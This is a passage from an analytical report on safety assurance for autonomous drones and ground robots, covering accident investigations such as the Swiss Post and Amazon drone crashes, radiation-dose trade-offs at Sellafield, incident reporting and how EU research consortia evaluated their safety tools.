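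Besides verifying the networks and parts of the control system, they used *online reachability*, which means calculating every position the vehicle could reach in the next few seconds, during the mission. Suppose its estimated position may be wrong by 0.5 metres and the current may push it sideways at up to 0.3 metres per second. After five seconds, it could be 2 metres off course. If a mooring chain is 1.8 metres to one side, the vehicle should respond now, even though it will probably miss the chain. If the current were at most 0.1 metres per second, the vehicle could drift no more than 1 metre off course and could safely continue.

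Both guarantees depend on the assumed limits and would no longer hold in a sudden current of 0.5 metres per second. The method also assumes that the sonar has detected the chain. Engineers would have to count failures over many missions at sea to find out how often the vehicle misses an obstacle or loses a real pipe.

### Inspecting beyond the pilot's sight

Power lines and railways are too long for a pilot to keep a drone in sight from one place. If the pilot can see it for 500 metres in each direction, inspecting 50 kilometres of line takes about 50 positions, some of them beside the track or on rough ground. Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) means the pilot doesn't have to travel between these positions, but can no longer look out for a walker below or a helicopter approaching along the line.

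Sellafield has the same problem on a smaller scale. Donaldson reports that the drone team had two aircraft for beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flights and was applying for permission to use them. The team wanted to inspect places such as the back of a ventilation stack, where a pilot can't stand with a clear view. It also hoped to fly from an off-site control room in an emergency.

Under SORA, a single village can raise the ground risk class of a long rural flight, so an operator might do better to inspect that part of the route separately, with the pilot watching the drone.

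A safety record reported in distance can look stronger than it is. A drone that inspected 10,000 kilometres of line at 10 metres per second would fly for only about 280 hours. Even if it never crashed, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate would be about one crash every 93 hours.

Automatic flights can also leave the area that the operator assessed. In July 2017 a survey drone was following programmed waypoints along the shore at Hinkley Point, in south-west England. A change in the wind widened its turns and carried it over a nearby construction site, according to Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2017). The drone then began a programmed descent and hit a crane about 250 metres inland. A monitor that blocked descent outside the survey area might have prevented the collision.

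SESAME, the project behind the three-drone experiment, also worked on inspection. CORDIS lists a paper that applies SORA to several drones inspecting aircraft at an airport, and another on using drones and machine learning to estimate the reliability of wind turbines. To judge the drones' performance, engineers would also need the number of flight hours, aborted inspections and near misses.

### Whether removing people makes the work safer

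Operators often justify these robots on the grounds that they keep people out of danger. A Sellafield worker quoted in IoT Insider's *Using Spot for a spotless nuclear clean up* says his team used to send in two people, with up to seven others supporting them, and that an hour's work could take four hours to prepare. The Spot robot works for about an hour on one battery charge while its operator sits somewhere safe.

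There is also a strong case for inspecting Sellafield's outdoor ventilation ducts by drone. Workers once had to put up scaffolding to inspect them and still could not see the tops of many. A drone removes the risk of a worker falling, and the team can usually keep people away from the area below it.

In an emergency, using a robot may avoid sending someone into a damaged building. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a remotely driven robot sent into one to open a valve, which it reached in about 10 minutes after passing debris and metal hanging from the ceiling. The robot then needed decontamination, which can expose people to the same hazardous substances.

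A fair comparison has to include this kind of work. For radiation, a robot reduces the total dose only if

E > M + rR + cC

E is the dose that workers would receive by doing the job themselves, and M is the dose from maintaining and cleaning the robot, both per mission. The chance that someone has to rescue the robot is r, and R is the dose to the rescuers. The chance of an accident is c, and C is the dose it causes.

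Suppose the robot replaces two workers who would each receive 0.1 mSv, so E is 0.2 mSv. Maintenance adds 0.02 mSv per mission, a rescue adds 1 mSv, and an accident adds 2 mSv. If 5% of missions need a rescue and 1% cause an accident, the robot adds an average of 0.09 mSv per mission, well below the 0.2 mSv it avoids, so it is worthwhile. If 20% need a rescue and the accident rate stays at 1%, it adds 0.24 mSv and raises the total dose.

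Leaving a broken robot in place temporarily reduces R to zero, but whoever eventually clears the area must also remove the robot and its battery.

The comparison changes if nobody would have done the job in person. The NDA describes a project to dismantle an entire cell that people cannot enter because of the radiation. Using a robot there avoids no exposure, so E is zero and any rescue or maintenance adds to the dose. The project may still be justified, because an old cell full of radioactive equipment can become more dangerous the longer it stands. IoT Insider quotes a Sellafield manager who says Spot allowed work planned for the late 2020s to start early. Starting early could be a larger benefit than the dose saved on each entry, but it is harder to measure.

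| Part of the comparison | What the source reports | What is still needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure avoided | Two workers no longer enter for an hour's work | Dose per entry | IoT Insider |
| Maintenance | Some repairs require people in air-fed suits | Hours and doses | Donaldson |
| Rescue | The team had not yet sent another uncrewed vehicle to retrieve a fallen drone | Number of stuck drones and human rescues | Donaldson |
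| New hazards | A collision in a pond is assumed to cause less than 2 mSv | Chance of a collision | Anderson and Dennis |

None of these sources measured both sides of the comparison, and the official target has the same weakness. ONR's *Innovative use of robots and unmanned aerial vehicles at Sellafield* (2023) describes an aim to halve, by 2030, the decommissioning work that people do directly in hazardous environments. A site could meet this target by using robots for the easy jobs while its workers received most of their radiation dose on the difficult ones.

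ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) recommends that operators weigh the benefits and risks of an AI system against the alternatives over its whole lifetime, although ONR accepts that there is often little real-world data for this. The document is based on discussions of AI for inspecting welds and sorting waste, but the same reasoning applies to mobile robots. Regulators at a workshop reported in Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues' *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) also wanted plans for recovering failed robots.

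Nuclear sites can readily collect the missing data because they already monitor their workers' radiation doses. Sellafield could record the total dose for each completed inspection, with and without a robot, including the dose workers receive while repairing, cleaning or rescuing the robot. It would have to compare similar inspections, since robots may get the most dangerous ones. ONR advises operators to start with stricter controls when an AI system's reliability is uncertain, and to relax them as they learn more. Counting robot rescues per 100 missions would help operators decide when to relax the controls.

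## Accident investigations and operating records

A count of crashes or rescues is more useful when someone finds out why each one happened. National accident investigators do this for some drones, so engineers can compare the claims in a safety argument with how the machine behaved in service.

### The Swiss hospital drones

In 2019 Swiss Post lost two hospital delivery drones in Zurich within four months. Both were Matternet M2s, which have four rotors and weigh up to 13 kilograms. They fly a programmed route while a flight director watches from a control room. Swiss Post had completed more than 3,000 drone flights by April 2019, according to the Universal Postal Union.

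The case for flying over a city relied heavily on a parachute. If the drone lost its satellite position for more than 5 seconds, tilted abnormally or strayed more than 100 metres sideways, its emergency system would stop the motors, release the parachute and sound a warning. The drone would then come down at 3 to 5 metres per second. The flight director could not trigger the parachute by hand.

The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) investigated both crashes. According to STSB's *Summarischer Bericht*, a drone carrying blood samples lost satellite positioning over Lake Zurich on 25 January, about a minute after take-off. A connector with closely spaced pins had very probably short-circuited and cut the power to the satellite receiver. The parachute opened, and the drone landed on the water and sank. Nobody was hurt, and the samples survived. Matternet then added a second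 receiver and a backup power supply to every drone of this version.

The drone that crashed on 9 May was returning empty to the University Hospital. STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* gives this sequence:

1. About 47 seconds after take-off, the drone began to vibrate strongly. The STSB never established why, but suspects a bird strike or earlier damage to a propeller.
2. The drone had three motion sensors, but its software used only two of them, and their readings began to disagree.
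3. The drone pitched back and forth for some 20 seconds. The disagreement then passed a set limit, and the emergency system stopped all four motors about 100 metres above a wood.
4. The parachute came out, but the jolt pulled its line against a sharp edge on the drone, and the line snapped.
5. The drone fell to the forest floor about 50 metres from a group of young children and their two teachers. None of them heard the warning signal.

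An 11-kilogram drone that falls 100 metres hits the ground with about 11,000 joules of kinetic energy, ignoring air resistance. Such a fall takes about 4.5 seconds, but the STSB reports only two seconds between the motors stopping and the impact, so either the height or the timing must be wrong.

The claim that the parachute would slow the drone whenever the emergency system released it proved false. The January landing had seemed to confirm this claim, and in April Swiss Post stated that the safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly", according to the International Post Corporation (2019). But that landing was only one successful opening, and it had damaged the drone. The parachute line was attached off-centre, and the jolt had broken a piece out of the casing. The STSB treated the broken piece as a sign that the parachute had slowed the fall. The damage could also have prompted someone to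 check what else the line might press against.

The investigators came close to predicting the May crash. In April they criticised the design because the parachute was its only automatic emergency procedure, and calculated that the drone could hit the ground with up to 13,000 joules if the parachute failed. But they were worried about the battery that released the parachute, not the line, and they made no formal recommendation. A standard for drone parachutes had included a warning against sharp edges since September 2018.

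Two outside firms had also assessed the risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the Swiss aviation office had reviewed the technical risks. Reviewers can easily miss a sharp edge if they work mainly from documents. Repeatedly opening the parachute at full speed and inspecting the line each time would have been more likely to reveal it.

### What changed before flights resumed

Matternet removed the sharp edges, covered the contact area with steel and added a second line. It also fitted a louder siren and cut the top speed from 20 to 16 metres per second. An independent body had to validate the parachute before flights resumed. Flights restarted in Lugano in January 2020. Swiss Post moved the Zurich route over the forest further east.

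The sensor problem is harder to judge. When two sensors disagree, software cannot determine which one is wrong, but with three it can use the two that agree. In the May crash, the unused sensor still agreed with one of the two in use. Matternet had chosen one sensor with vibration damping and one without, which was reasonable at the time because those two had agreed best in test flights that January.

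A week before the crash, the maker of the flight controller had posted a bulletin on an internet forum recommending the use of all three sensors. Matternet said the bulletin did not cover its controllers, which it had bought earlier. Its software could not have compared all three in any case, because it was based on a 2017 version that could compare only two. After the crash, Matternet switched to the two damped sensors and kept the third as a backup in case both failed. Its list of changes does not include comparing all three.

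Swiss Post also appointed a board of aviation experts, which concluded that the safety processes had been "at a high standard even before the incidents". Even if that is right, those processes did not catch a badly placed edge.

The STSB and the aviation office still disagree about what counts as a safe landing. The STSB calculated that the empty drone would land with about 118 joules of energy even under a working parachute. Many authorities treat 80 joules as the limit for fatal injuries. The aviation office objected, in a reply published by the STSB, that the 80-joule figure comes from research on fast, penetrating projectiles. The American crash tests partly support this objection, since energy before impact predicted head injuries poorly.

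### When one fault defeats several protections

The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) recommended using more propellers. It estimated that motor failures would bring down a four-rotor drone about once in 400 hours and a six-rotor drone about once in 85,000 hours. These estimates assume that the motors fail independently, and extra motors would not help if the software shut them all off.

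Two of Amazon's six-propeller MK30 delivery drones shut down their motors in mid-air at a test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024, four minutes apart and at heights of about 66 and 56 metres. The software had registered the drones as being on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the official record, lists the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update.

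*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, traces the false readings to laser height sensors. Amazon's previous model also had two metal switches underneath that closed when they touched the ground, and its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. The company calls the article misleading and says it found other ways to replicate the switches.

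The article also lists rain as a cause, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB, in its final report, found no rain in the area that day. Whether or not it rained, engineers could have tested for the weakness with fault injection, feeding the software a false "landed" reading at 60 metres and checking that the motors kept running. The crashes happened during a test of the update, so testing found the fault before it hurt anyone.

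In March 2025 a Phoenix Wings delivery drone shut down in flight and crashed while approaching a landing site next to Coventry Hospital in Britain. A safety measure, the use of a second pilot with a separate controller, contributed to the crash. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) blamed a software bug combined with a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots' controllers. The safety pilot's controller had stayed in the "disarm" position when the drone took off. Five consecutive flights just before this one had not exposed the problem, but a test that started with the controllers in different positions might have. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation, reprints the findings and gives their source as a form that the pilot submitted.

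A single fault can also affect both a machine and the boundary meant to contain it. Four days after the Coventry crash, one of 540 drones in a light show in Durham climbed to 196 metres, left its permitted area and fell into a hedge. The AAIB reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's position and altitude estimates. A virtual boundary depends on those estimates, so the fault that sent the drone off course may also have delayed its automatic shutdown.

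The Durham organisers kept people out of a 60-metre-wide strip around the display, and the drone landed 50 metres beyond it. SORA's height-based buffer would have contained the fall if the organisers had allowed for a climb to 196 metres.

### A crane and several cables

On 1 October 2025 two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews scanned the surrounding rooftops for obstacles every morning and again around midday. That morning they scanned at 6:58 and found nothing. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. It was about 60 metres high, close to the drones' planned altitude. The first drone hit it at 9:49, according to the official narrative in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool for accident records. The second took off about seven minutes later and hit it at 9:58.

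The scans could support a claim that the route was clear at 6:58, but Amazon needed it to stay clear until midday. It would have helped if the site had reported new cranes to the operator, or if a rule had grounded the fleet when a drone disappeared. The second crash is more worrying because the first had already revealed the obstacle.

Overhead cables are a more common obstacle. The MK30 drops its parcels from about 4 metres, so on many streets it passes cable height twice per delivery. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then landed safely. Amazon reported the incident itself, and the FAA looked into it. The NTSB called it a "non-action event" and did not investigate, FLYING reports.

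A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* adds that the NTSB is investigating this time. The Waco incident, which damaged a propeller, was a useful warning, but it is not yet known whether a fuller inquiry there would have prevented this crash.

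### Injuries from ground robots

No national body investigates ground robots as routinely as aircraft, so most of the evidence comes from workplace records. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* is the most useful source for the United States, where employers must report amputations, eye losses and injuries that put a worker in hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022:

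| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, and fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The leg fractures fit the earlier estimate of how hard a loaded delivery cabinet could hit a shin. But the reports cover workers, not patients or visitors, and leave out minor injuries such as bruises. "Mobile" is also a broader category than "autonomous", since it can include vehicles that follow a fixed track.

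Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in reports about surgical robots submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. These need to be counted separately because a surgeon controls the robot's instruments and some of the deaths came from the ordinary risks of surgery. The figures are therefore almost no help in judging the safety of robots that steer themselves.

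Injuries in public places often become known by chance. In September 2023, a Starship delivery robot reportedly reversed abruptly into an Arizona State University employee and injured her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 813*. 404 Media obtained the police report through a public records request. The company had offered the woman its insurance details and promotional codes for its food delivery service.

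The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. The entry is only a lead to follow up, because its summary is machine-written and it also contains an explanation about humanoid robots that had not harmed anyone.

Robots also broke glass panels in two Chicago bus shelters, according to the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026). In one of these crashes, the robot failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned of this hazard. A hospital with glass doors could respond to the Chicago crash by repeating its own detection tests.

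Published records of injuries from hospital delivery robots are scarce. This is weak evidence that the robots are safe, because a hospital may record a patient knocked over by a robot only as a fall.

### Calculating a rate

A crash rate needs a count of crashes and a count of flights or hours from the same period. Few operators publish both.

| Fleet | Amount of use | Incidents | Who supplied the numbers |
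|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post drones, to April 2019 | More than 3,000 flights | One emergency landing | Swiss Post, with the landing confirmed by the STSB |
| Wing and Zipline drones | More than 2 million deliveries combined | No matching total | The companies |
| Amazon drones | More than 100 deliveries by 2023, with no update by late 2025 | Several crashes on record | Amazon for deliveries, US authorities for crashes |
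| Mobile robots in US workplaces | Unknown | 23 severe accidents in eight years | Employers |

Only the Swiss record allows a simple calculation of a rate. One emergency landing in 3,000 flights is about 0.03%. With only one event, the 95% limits on the expected number are 0.025 and 5.57, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 120,000 flights to one in 540.

The rate also depends on when the count stops. The May crash came about a month after the count ended. No later flight total is available, so this estimate uses the same 3,000 flights. Including both losses doubles the rate to one in 1,500, with an interval of roughly one in 12,000 to one in 400.

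Nobody was hurt, so neither result is an injury rate. If every flight took eight minutes, as on the lake route, 3,000 flights would total 400 hours. By the 3/n rule, 400 hours without a death can only rule out rates above about one death per 130 hours, whereas SORA's target is less than one death per million hours.

Companies can also report their testing in whichever unit looks best. When Swiss Post announced the restart, it reported over 2,000 test flights covering 17,000 kilometres, and added that this "equates to over 13,000 flights" between the two Lugano hospitals. The arithmetic is right, but both drones that crashed had got into trouble within about a minute of take-off. For faults like those, the relevant figure is the number of actual flights, just over 2,000.

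Investigations are much better at finding causes, because a single accident can reveal one. One cut parachute line showed that the attachment was dangerous, however many flights had gone well. This works only if the evidence is recorded and survives. Investigators could not recover the detailed flight path from the memory cards of the drone that sank in Lake Zurich. After a Tekever drone crashed in Wales in March 2025, the manufacturer named a failed control servo as the most probable cause. The AAIB notes that the drone had recorded the commands to its servos but not the positions they reached.

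### Who has to report what

Reporting duties vary by machine and country. Switzerland requires operators to report any drone incident that injures someone, seriously damages or destroys the drone, or involves a collision or near-collision with a crewed aircraft. Several US states permit delivery robots on pavements, but their laws typically do not require incident reports, according to the blog Failure First. Most such rules would not count a robot braking just in time to avoid a patient as an incident, though a rise in these events could warn of a future injury.

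Not every reported accident is fully investigated. In August 2025 a British police drone hit a cable while taking off in Sheerness, Kent, then struck a member of the public, who needed hospital treatment for a hand injury. The AAIB (2026) handled the case as "record-only", relying largely on the operator's account. It warns that the accuracy of such information "cannot be assured". DroneXL (2026) reports that the injured person was a child and criticises the lack of a full inquiry. Dronedesk's *AAIB record-only UAS investigation analysis* collects 415 record-only cases, which would be a lot to investigate fully.

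### Proposals for mandatory reporting

*Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) argues that people cannot easily consent to automated cars without independent information about their safety, and calls for reporting like aviation's. It praises California for publishing incidents involving automated cars. A similar rule for delivery robots and drones could require operators to report injuries, emergency stops, emergency landings, and total operating hours for each software version. The hours are essential because a company with a large fleet would otherwise look more dangerous than one that hardly operates.

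A related proposal would put an "ethical black box" in every robot. A World Economic Forum article (2022) describes the box as an internal record of the robot's inputs and the actions that followed, which investigators could examine after an accident. Such a record would help explain why the Arizona robot suddenly reversed.

Regulators can investigate selectively if mandatory reporting brings in too many trivial events, so the volume of reports is not a good reason to leave events unrecorded. Operators can generate much of the data automatically, and Matternet already uses software to check the log of every flight for errors.

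Companies also fear that honest reports will expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Under a voluntary system this fear is justified, because a company that reports its failures looks worse than one that stays silent. Requiring every company to report reduces this disadvantage. Aviation also separates safety investigations from decisions about blame, and the STSB states that the only purpose of its reports is to prevent accidents. Lawyers may still use the facts that investigators publish.

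Privacy is a stronger objection in hospitals. A black box that saved camera images would record patients in their nightclothes and visitors who never agreed to it. The robot could store only speeds, distances and detections, which would be enough to investigate late braking. But if it failed to detect the arm of a patient lying on the floor and ran over it, that record would contain no sign of the arm, and investigators would need the images to find out why. One compromise is to overwrite the images every few minutes and keep them only after a collision or an emergency stop. Staff would also need a button to save the recording, because the robot might not detect that it had driven over an arm.

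## How publicly funded consortia organise and test the work

Many of the methods meant to prevent such accidents come from *consortia*, in which universities, robot makers and future users share a public grant. A consortium can test a robot on a working farm or power line, and ask a regulator what evidence would convince it. Few university laboratories can do either alone. But the grant lasts for a fixed term of a few years, and the partners usually judge their own results.

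### From a funding call to a final report

A funder publishes a call describing the research it wants. Groups of partners write competing proposals, and outside experts score them. The winners divide the work into *work packages*, each with its own tasks, budget and deadlines, and promise *deliverables* such as reports and software. Reviewers appointed by the funder check progress at intervals, and the funder can withhold money if the work falls short.

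SESAME, the project behind the three-drone experiment, ran from January 2021 to December 2023 on about €7.0 million from the EU. CORDIS's *Multi-robot systems of the future* lists a coordinator and 17 other participants. An equal split would have given each of the 18 about €390,000, enough for one or two researchers.

The Open Group, a standards organisation, coordinated the project. The University of York (2021), which directed the technical work, named robot makers such as KUKA and research institutes such as Fraunhofer among the partners. It also named organisations that would use the robots, including the Cyprus Civil Defence Agency and the Luxembourg winegrower Domaine Kox. The task numbers in the deliverables that CORDIS lists reveal how they divided the technical work:

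| Work package | Main subject |
|---|---|
| 2 | Abilities that several robots share, such as combining their sensor data |
| 3 | Executable scenarios, which are models of a mission that software can use to configure the robots |
| 4 | Safety analysis |
| 5 | Security analysis, including attacks on the monitors themselves |
| 6 | Testing, including simulation and checks on learned components |
| 7 | Models and software that run on the robots during a mission |

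Specialists can work on these subjects in parallel, but somebody has to fit the parts together afterwards. The partners planned an initial and a final version of the main tools and of the platform that combined them. A pilot that starts only after the final version is ready has little time left. If the tools were ready six months before the end of the project, and three robots then worked 40 hours a week until it finished, they would log about 3,100 hours. Even with no incidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, by the 3/n rule.

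SESAME had five industrial pilots, in healthcare, inspection, farming and manufacturing. York's list of partners includes no hospital. A participating Spanish robot maker, PAL Robotics, handled the hospital work. The company says it deployed a team of mobile robots in a "hospital environment", where each robot ran its own safety functions and a separate computer planned their routes. It doesn't report operating hours or the number of collisions or near misses. A hospital partner would have had more reason to count these incidents, since its own patients would have been near the robots.

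### The idea inherited from DEIS

SESAME's central idea, the EDDI, grew out of DEIS, an EU project that ended in December 2019. The DEIS researchers wanted every component to carry a *Digital Dependability Identity* (DDI), which *DEIS* (2021) describes as a living, modular assurance case. The DDI would hold the component's safety claims and the evidence for them in a form software can read.

If the maker of the delivery robot bought a laser scanner, the scanner's DDI might contain a guarantee that the scanner detects a leg 4 metres away when its window is clean, along with the tests that support this. The robot maker's software would compare the guarantee with the robot's requirement. If the supplier later reduced the range to 3 metres, the software could find every claim that relied on the old figure.

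Machines that first interact during operation need another check because nobody has tested them together. For this check, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, used ConSerts as a first version of the DDI. SESAME later adopted these certificates for its drones. For example, a lift might guarantee that its doors stay open for 20 seconds, and the delivery robot would enter only if it needed less time.

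DEIS had already planned for identities that could run in the field. As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, SESAME extended them with software for monitoring, diagnosis and response. Fraunhofer, the University of Hull and the engineering company AVL worked on both projects. Work on the idea continued largely because the same people won a second grant, which began a year after the first one ended.

### Who judged the results

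The best public evaluation of the DDI comes from the people who developed it. *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems*, by Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues, describes how four companies tried it on their own products. Siemens tried it on an emergency brake function for trains, AVL on a convoy of automated trucks, General Motors on a system that monitors a driver's health, and a small Irish company on an app for cancer doctors.

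Each company's own team used expert judgement and consensus to score its product from 0 to 1 on a set of quality measures, once without the DDI and once with it. People from the project's partners, who also wrote the paper, had selected 58 of the 185 measures available in three international standards.

| Group of measures | Average gain during design (four companies) | Average gain during operation (two companies) |
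|---|---|---|
| Quality for the user | 25.2 points | 15.9 points |
| System and software | 10.9 points | 17.4 points |
| Data | 17.5 points | 26.8 points |

The paper calls these gains percentages, but they are differences on a 100-point scale, so a rise from 0.39 to 0.56 counts as 17.

Efficiency had the largest average gain during design, at 39 points. More than half of that came from Siemens, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.95 and explained that it was "expecting" to achieve more in the same time, which is a forecast rather than a measurement. Without Siemens, the average gain falls to 22 points.

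The reliability figures contain a mistake. The table shows Siemens's score falling from 0.75 to 0.63 with the DDI, which would make the average gain for the four companies 2.5 points, but it lists the average as 7.0.

Even if the scores were accurate, we could learn little from them about injuries. Under "freedom from risk", the authors selected only economic risk, although the standard they used has a separate category for health and safety. The evaluation is evidence that engineers at four companies found the DDI useful, or expected to, but not that it made anyone safer.

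SESAME's public results contain even fewer numbers. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report, claims "significant improvements" from the industrial evaluations but gives no figures. The partners published their evaluation method, but none of the roughly 40 public deliverables on CORDIS reports how the five pilots performed. The partners may have put those results in confidential documents, which are available to the EU's reviewers but not to a hospital choosing a robot.

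In the drone pilot, the developers tested the same drones with and without their system, and chose the faults themselves. An outside evaluator could have kept the faults secret from them until the day of the test, as AMLAS requires for the images used to verify a learned detector.

The EU has also paid for evaluation through competitions. According to CORDIS, the METRICS project organised them in four areas of robotics, using common evaluation methods. Competitions make it harder for a team to choose a test that favours its own system. The organisers can also check a team's results by re-running them, as they did in the 2024 drone-testing competition. However, competitions are short, so they reveal little about rare faults.

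### Other ways to pay for the work

The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes a £12 million programme that ran from 2018 to 2023, funded by the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* gives the investment as £10 million, so the charity probably paid for most of the programme. The programme funded 26 demonstrator projects, including the work on mine drones and infusion pumps. Split evenly, the £12 million would have given each project about £460,000, but York also used the programme to develop AMLAS and SACE.

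York's main advantage was continued funding. The programme became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. York could therefore revise SACE in July 2026, four years after first issuing it, whereas SESAME ran for three years in total.

York's demonstrators have the same weakness in evaluation as the EU pilots. The claim that they influenced regulation and policy comes from the university itself. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* announced a review of all 26, but the centre produced that review itself. There is better evidence that outsiders can use York's methods, since a Swedish team applied AMLAS to the SMIRK pedestrian detector.

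COVR used part of its EU grant to make small awards to companies and laboratories that applied to try its test protocols on their own robots. It funded about 60 experiments. This approach brings in many more users than a fixed group of partners would, and people who did not write a protocol are more likely to notice an unclear step. Because these users were paid, a better sign of success would be how many used the protocols again at their own expense.

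CRADLE is a British partnership between the University of Manchester and Amentum, an engineering firm that works on nuclear sites. The partnership also receives public research money. Assurance is one of its five research themes and has leaders from both the university and the firm. A firm that expects to use the results has a reason to maintain them. But it may also steer the research towards its own customers, so work such as Safe-ROS might suit a nuclear store better than a hospital.

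Since 2020, state, local and tribal governments in the FAA's BEYOND programme have worked with drone operators on flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as deliveries and inspections, and given data to the FAA to help it write its rules. The operators are already flying, so they can collect more flight hours than a research prototype could. But even with the regulator directly involved, the general American rule for such flights is still unfinished after six years.

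Britain's Robotics Adoption Hubs, which have £40 million to help businesses start using robots, and a new US National Science Foundation centre led from Texas both launched in 2026 and face the same choices. A hub that measures success by the number of robots its clients install has little incentive to discourage an unsafe purchase. Giving safety assurance its own staff and budget, as CRADLE does, would reduce this problem. Requiring every supported site to publish its operating hours and near misses would also help.

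### What regulators and engineers asked for

In September 2024 CRADLE invited six British bodies to Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. They were the regulators for workplaces, nuclear sites, shipping, aviation and the environment, and the rail industry's safety and standards board. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) grouped the answers by topic to keep the bodies anonymous. This may have encouraged them to speak frankly, but a company cannot tell which requests came from the body that will judge its robot.

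The participants wanted engineers to start the safety case early in the design and record the alternatives they considered. They wanted it to state its assumptions and cover the robot's fallback modes as well as normal operation. They also wanted tests to demonstrate that the safety system is independent of the AI. CRADLE's own Safe-ROS prototype would need more work to meet that request, because its safety function shared a computer and a scanner with the navigation software.

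Smaller groups then considered particular robots. The rail group was concerned that a robot might stray onto a working line, and that it would handle trespassers worse than a person would. The nuclear group pointed out that a mapping error could make a robot miss part of an inspection. This would not injure anyone immediately, but a crack might go unnoticed. The group also wanted engineers to limit safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system, and to use hardware protection against software errors.

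Participants wanted evidence that an operator can intervene, and the nuclear group also wanted the robot to handle failures without an operator. Both requests make sense for a robot whose radio link can fail, but its engineers must then assure the operator's controls, the automatic response and the handover between them. This is more work than assuring only the controls or only the automatic response.

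Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants were willing to plan for assurance from the start of a design. CRADLE was already promoting this approach, so the people who accepted its invitation may have been more sympathetic to it than most.

A second workshop, ERAS, took place in the Netherlands in June 2024. Thirty people, nearly all from universities, spent five days on the engineering of reliable autonomous systems. Farrell and colleagues published the resulting list of challenges in June 2026. It includes:

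- modelling places that nobody can fully predict
- verifying learned components, particularly those that interpret camera images
- closing the gap between models and real machines
- combining proofs, simulations and physical tests into one convincing argument
- showing that parts which are safe separately remain safe together

The participants also saw a lack of shared benchmarks. Without them, it is hard to compare SESAME's monitors with a rival design, because each team tests on its own robot with its own set of faults. The participants had not agreed on how many tests are enough. They suggested that, for now, some AI may belong only in parts of a robot that are not critical to safety.

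Farrell and colleagues set out a timetable for solving these problems:

| Expected within | Examples |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Benchmark case studies, standard terms and templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | Reusable safety case patterns and tools that work together |
| More than 20 years | Robots that verify themselves, and broad acceptance by regulators |

Parts of this timetable look too slow. York has published reusable patterns since 2021, and hospitals already use robots to carry medicines, so they need regulators to decide what is acceptable well before the 2040s. The timetable also came almost entirely from researchers, since the list of participants includes one company and no regulator. But it suggests how ambitious SESAME was in promising an integrated set of tools after three years.

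People working in robotics outside these workshops describe similar problems. For a study published in 2020, Afsoon Afzal and colleagues interviewed 12 robotics practitioners, who described difficulties with the complexity of the real world, a shortage of standards and joining components together. In the same group's later survey of 82 robotics developers, respondents complained about unreliable simulators and about software interfaces that changed and broke existing tests. The samples are small, but the complaints about changing software apply directly to a consortium's tools.

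### What remains when the grant ends

SESAME's partners put their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. An archive entry, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues' *SESAME H2020 Project* (2025), contains no files and points to the GitHub code. The code may be available without anyone maintaining it, and robot software quickly becomes unusable without maintenance.

The drones in the SESAME experiment used ROS Noetic, which its developers stopped supporting in May 2025, seventeen months after the project finished. A rescue service that wanted the system today would have to move it to a newer version of ROS and repeat the tests. Skipping this work would be unsafe, because an attacker had pulled one of the drones off course with false ROS messages.

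Tools that existed before the project are more likely to be maintained after it ends. SESAME added features to HiP-HOPS, a fault analysis tool from the University of Hull, and to safeTbox, a Fraunhofer tool for safety engineering. Both tools have an owner with a reason to keep them working. The format that DEIS created for exchanging safety information also continued after that project ended, and researchers presented it at a reliability conference in 2023.

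Adoption in a standard or by a regulator would be stronger evidence of lasting value. DEIS used an existing standard format for its safety arguments, which makes them easier for others to read but does not make the DDI part of a standard. The final reports on DEIS and SESAME name no standard that includes the projects' methods, and no robot or drone that a regulator approved with the help of those methods. They also don't give the number of tools still in use.

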